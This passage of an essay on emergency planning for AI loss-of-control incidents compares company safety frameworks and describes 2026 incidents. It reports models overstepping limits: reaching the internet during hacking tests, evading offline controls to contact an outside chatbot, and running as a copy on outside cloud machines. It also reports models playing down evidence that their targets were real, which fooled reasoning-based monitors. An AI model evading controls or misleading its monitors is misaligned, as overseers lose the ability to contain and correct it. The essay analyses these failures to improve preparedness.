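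Chatham House also wants emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly or impose temporary restrictions, within limits set by courts and transparency rules, without first having to argue about their legal authority. But there is little agreement on what the conditions should be. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

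An automatic trigger is threat-specific because it works only for the events described in it. If the law specifies "a model that copies itself to outside computers", it may not cover thousands of agents that drain bank accounts without leaving their own servers. Governments could also let a named official activate the powers for a day or two, after which a judge would have to approve their continued use. This would be slower than an automatic trigger and easier to abuse, but it would cover unlisted events.

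Brennen's advice is more modest and easier to follow. She works at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. She argues that every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. The plan sets out what to do with the system while people find out why it failed, which can take weeks if the system is complex. American reactor operators similarly restore cooling before they know what went wrong. Brennen also wants organisations to decide beforehand who makes decisions, and when to keep watching a misbehaving system instead of stopping it, a choice that the people dealing with the rented model would face within hours.

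### What company frameworks prepare for

AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly threat-specific. A developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the capability, the developer must have particular safeguards before going further. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, calls these "if-then commitments". Supporters like them partly because people can agree on them even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which is useful under deep uncertainty.

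OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines severe harm as, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. For most of the risks, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous models. In the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, a model gives real help to people with only basic training. In the third, it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI does not deploy a model if too much risk remains after it adds safeguards.

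The framework also describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which is closer to all-hazards planning because staff use it for many kinds of incident. They decide how serious an incident is, alert the right teams, contain the problem, look for its cause and work out whether the law requires a report. But OpenAI describes this plan in only about two pages and doesn't say how quickly staff must take any of these steps. The public can therefore read the equivalent of an all-hazards plan's annexes, but only a summary of its base plan.

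Zhang and colleagues, who want China to require such frameworks, compare them to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. They place the frameworks' core in the first two of China's four phases, prevention and monitoring. This description is fair, and prevention may well be the better investment, but a country also needs plans for when prevention fails.

The frameworks also depend on companies writing and following them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish one. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight had not, including the three Chinese signatories they name. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem by stopping alone.

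### Had the companies foreseen the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. Two months before the Hugging Face break-in, its framework defined loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls. But the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers models used internally only "in some cases". A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did much of the damage in July, and did it during a test. The framework treats tests as a way to find danger before it can hurt anyone.

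So the danger was on OpenAI's list but came in a form the plan barely covered, much as Covid-19 did for British officials.

Anthropic writes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the four incidents. In each, the company had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target, but a setup error had left internet access on. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the models' reckless behaviour before, but it had never tested them with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its boundaries.

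Anthropic's tests now include one, which is sensible, although the company expects that other gaps remain. If a company adds a test for each incident after it happens, its list of tests will always describe past emergencies, as America's planning scenarios did after 2001.

The threat-specific approach also had a success that summer. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its older safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents this as a separate reason for caution, alongside the Hugging Face incident. The company stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Testing for a named capability had given it a warning before release, as intended. We can't tell how much of the delay OpenAI would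 have accepted without the public embarrassment of the break-in.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since extended the idea to an earlier stage. It argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any such training, rather than wait until release. It admits that arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

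### What the companies used when the plans ran out

Once the incidents came to light, the companies relied mostly on generic capacities. The first was the authority to stop work. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it began its search, before it understood what had happened, and later paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. It had already practised stopping for an unrelated reason in April, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because faulty tasks were building up faster than staff could fix them.

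Anthropic did all this after dropping its formal commitment to pause. A company whose leaders are willing to stop may not need a written promise. But these pauses were short and partial, and the promise was meant for a case where the company would lose far more, by stopping development altogether while competitors carried on.

Stopping first also proved wise because the first diagnosis was incomplete. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had played down evidence that their targets were real. Staff would have waited six weeks if they had needed the right explanation before acting.

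Good records were just as important. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs but missed some records, including those of the fourth incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million for an AI model to review, and the company found no further incidents as bad as the first four. Such records would help investigators after almost any AI accident, but only a company that has kept them and has the computing power to read them can complete such a search in weeks.

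Anthropic also had surge capacity, with mixed results. In April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because it expected its models to attract more capable attackers. Staff tightened access to important systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But the company later acknowledged that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the incidents happened. The extra engineers could fix known weaknesses, but someone first had to identify outside test environments as one of them.

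The same caution applies to the new monitoring systems. When Anthropic checked whether they would have caught the incidents, the systems that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. The systems that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify nothing in it as real. Two safeguards that both rely on the model's own account can fail together, just as two radio networks can if they share a power supply.

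OpenAI and Anthropic both called in outside experts. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident with the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published its own study of that incident and is also investigating Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks. A government could also have such experts on call, but it would have to agree terms with them beforehand, including what confidential material they may see.

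### Thirty-five seconds after the decision

OpenAI had a better-documented test on 20 September. A research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a task. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and TechSpot reports that the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

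OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It looked for the cause and added two independent barriers to the internet. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training that model. Few emergency plans give anyone the authority to stop an organisation's most important work for eleven days. OpenAI's leaders had that authority because they own the work, but a minister would need a law to stop a company's training.

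In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping models. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system connects all the work that models do on OpenAI's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system breaks down. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the halt works even if individual researchers have not built a stop function into their programs. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

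This capacity is generic because staff can use it without knowing why a model is misbehaving. It is also one of the few capabilities in AI emergency planning with a published standard. The difference in speed matters because companies now run many agents together. The same news report mentions 10,000 working on one mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds (an invented rate), together they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and nine million in two and a half hours.

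But the 35 seconds are counted from when someone decides to halt the system. If a person in September took two hours to judge whether the alert was serious, a faster switch would have saved only the last half-hour. OpenAI could find out how long the whole response takes by timing it from the first forbidden action to the halt, in unannounced drills at night and at weekends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the layers of protection around this system, including models that constantly try to break through the company's own barriers. Those attempts would give OpenAI many chances to time its response.

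The halt system also covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it couldn't stop the copy of the model that the cloud company found on Monday morning, which is running on somebody else's machines. To stop it, officials would need to know how quickly every large cloud company could identify the model, find its copies and shut them down. No government seems to have published such a figure.
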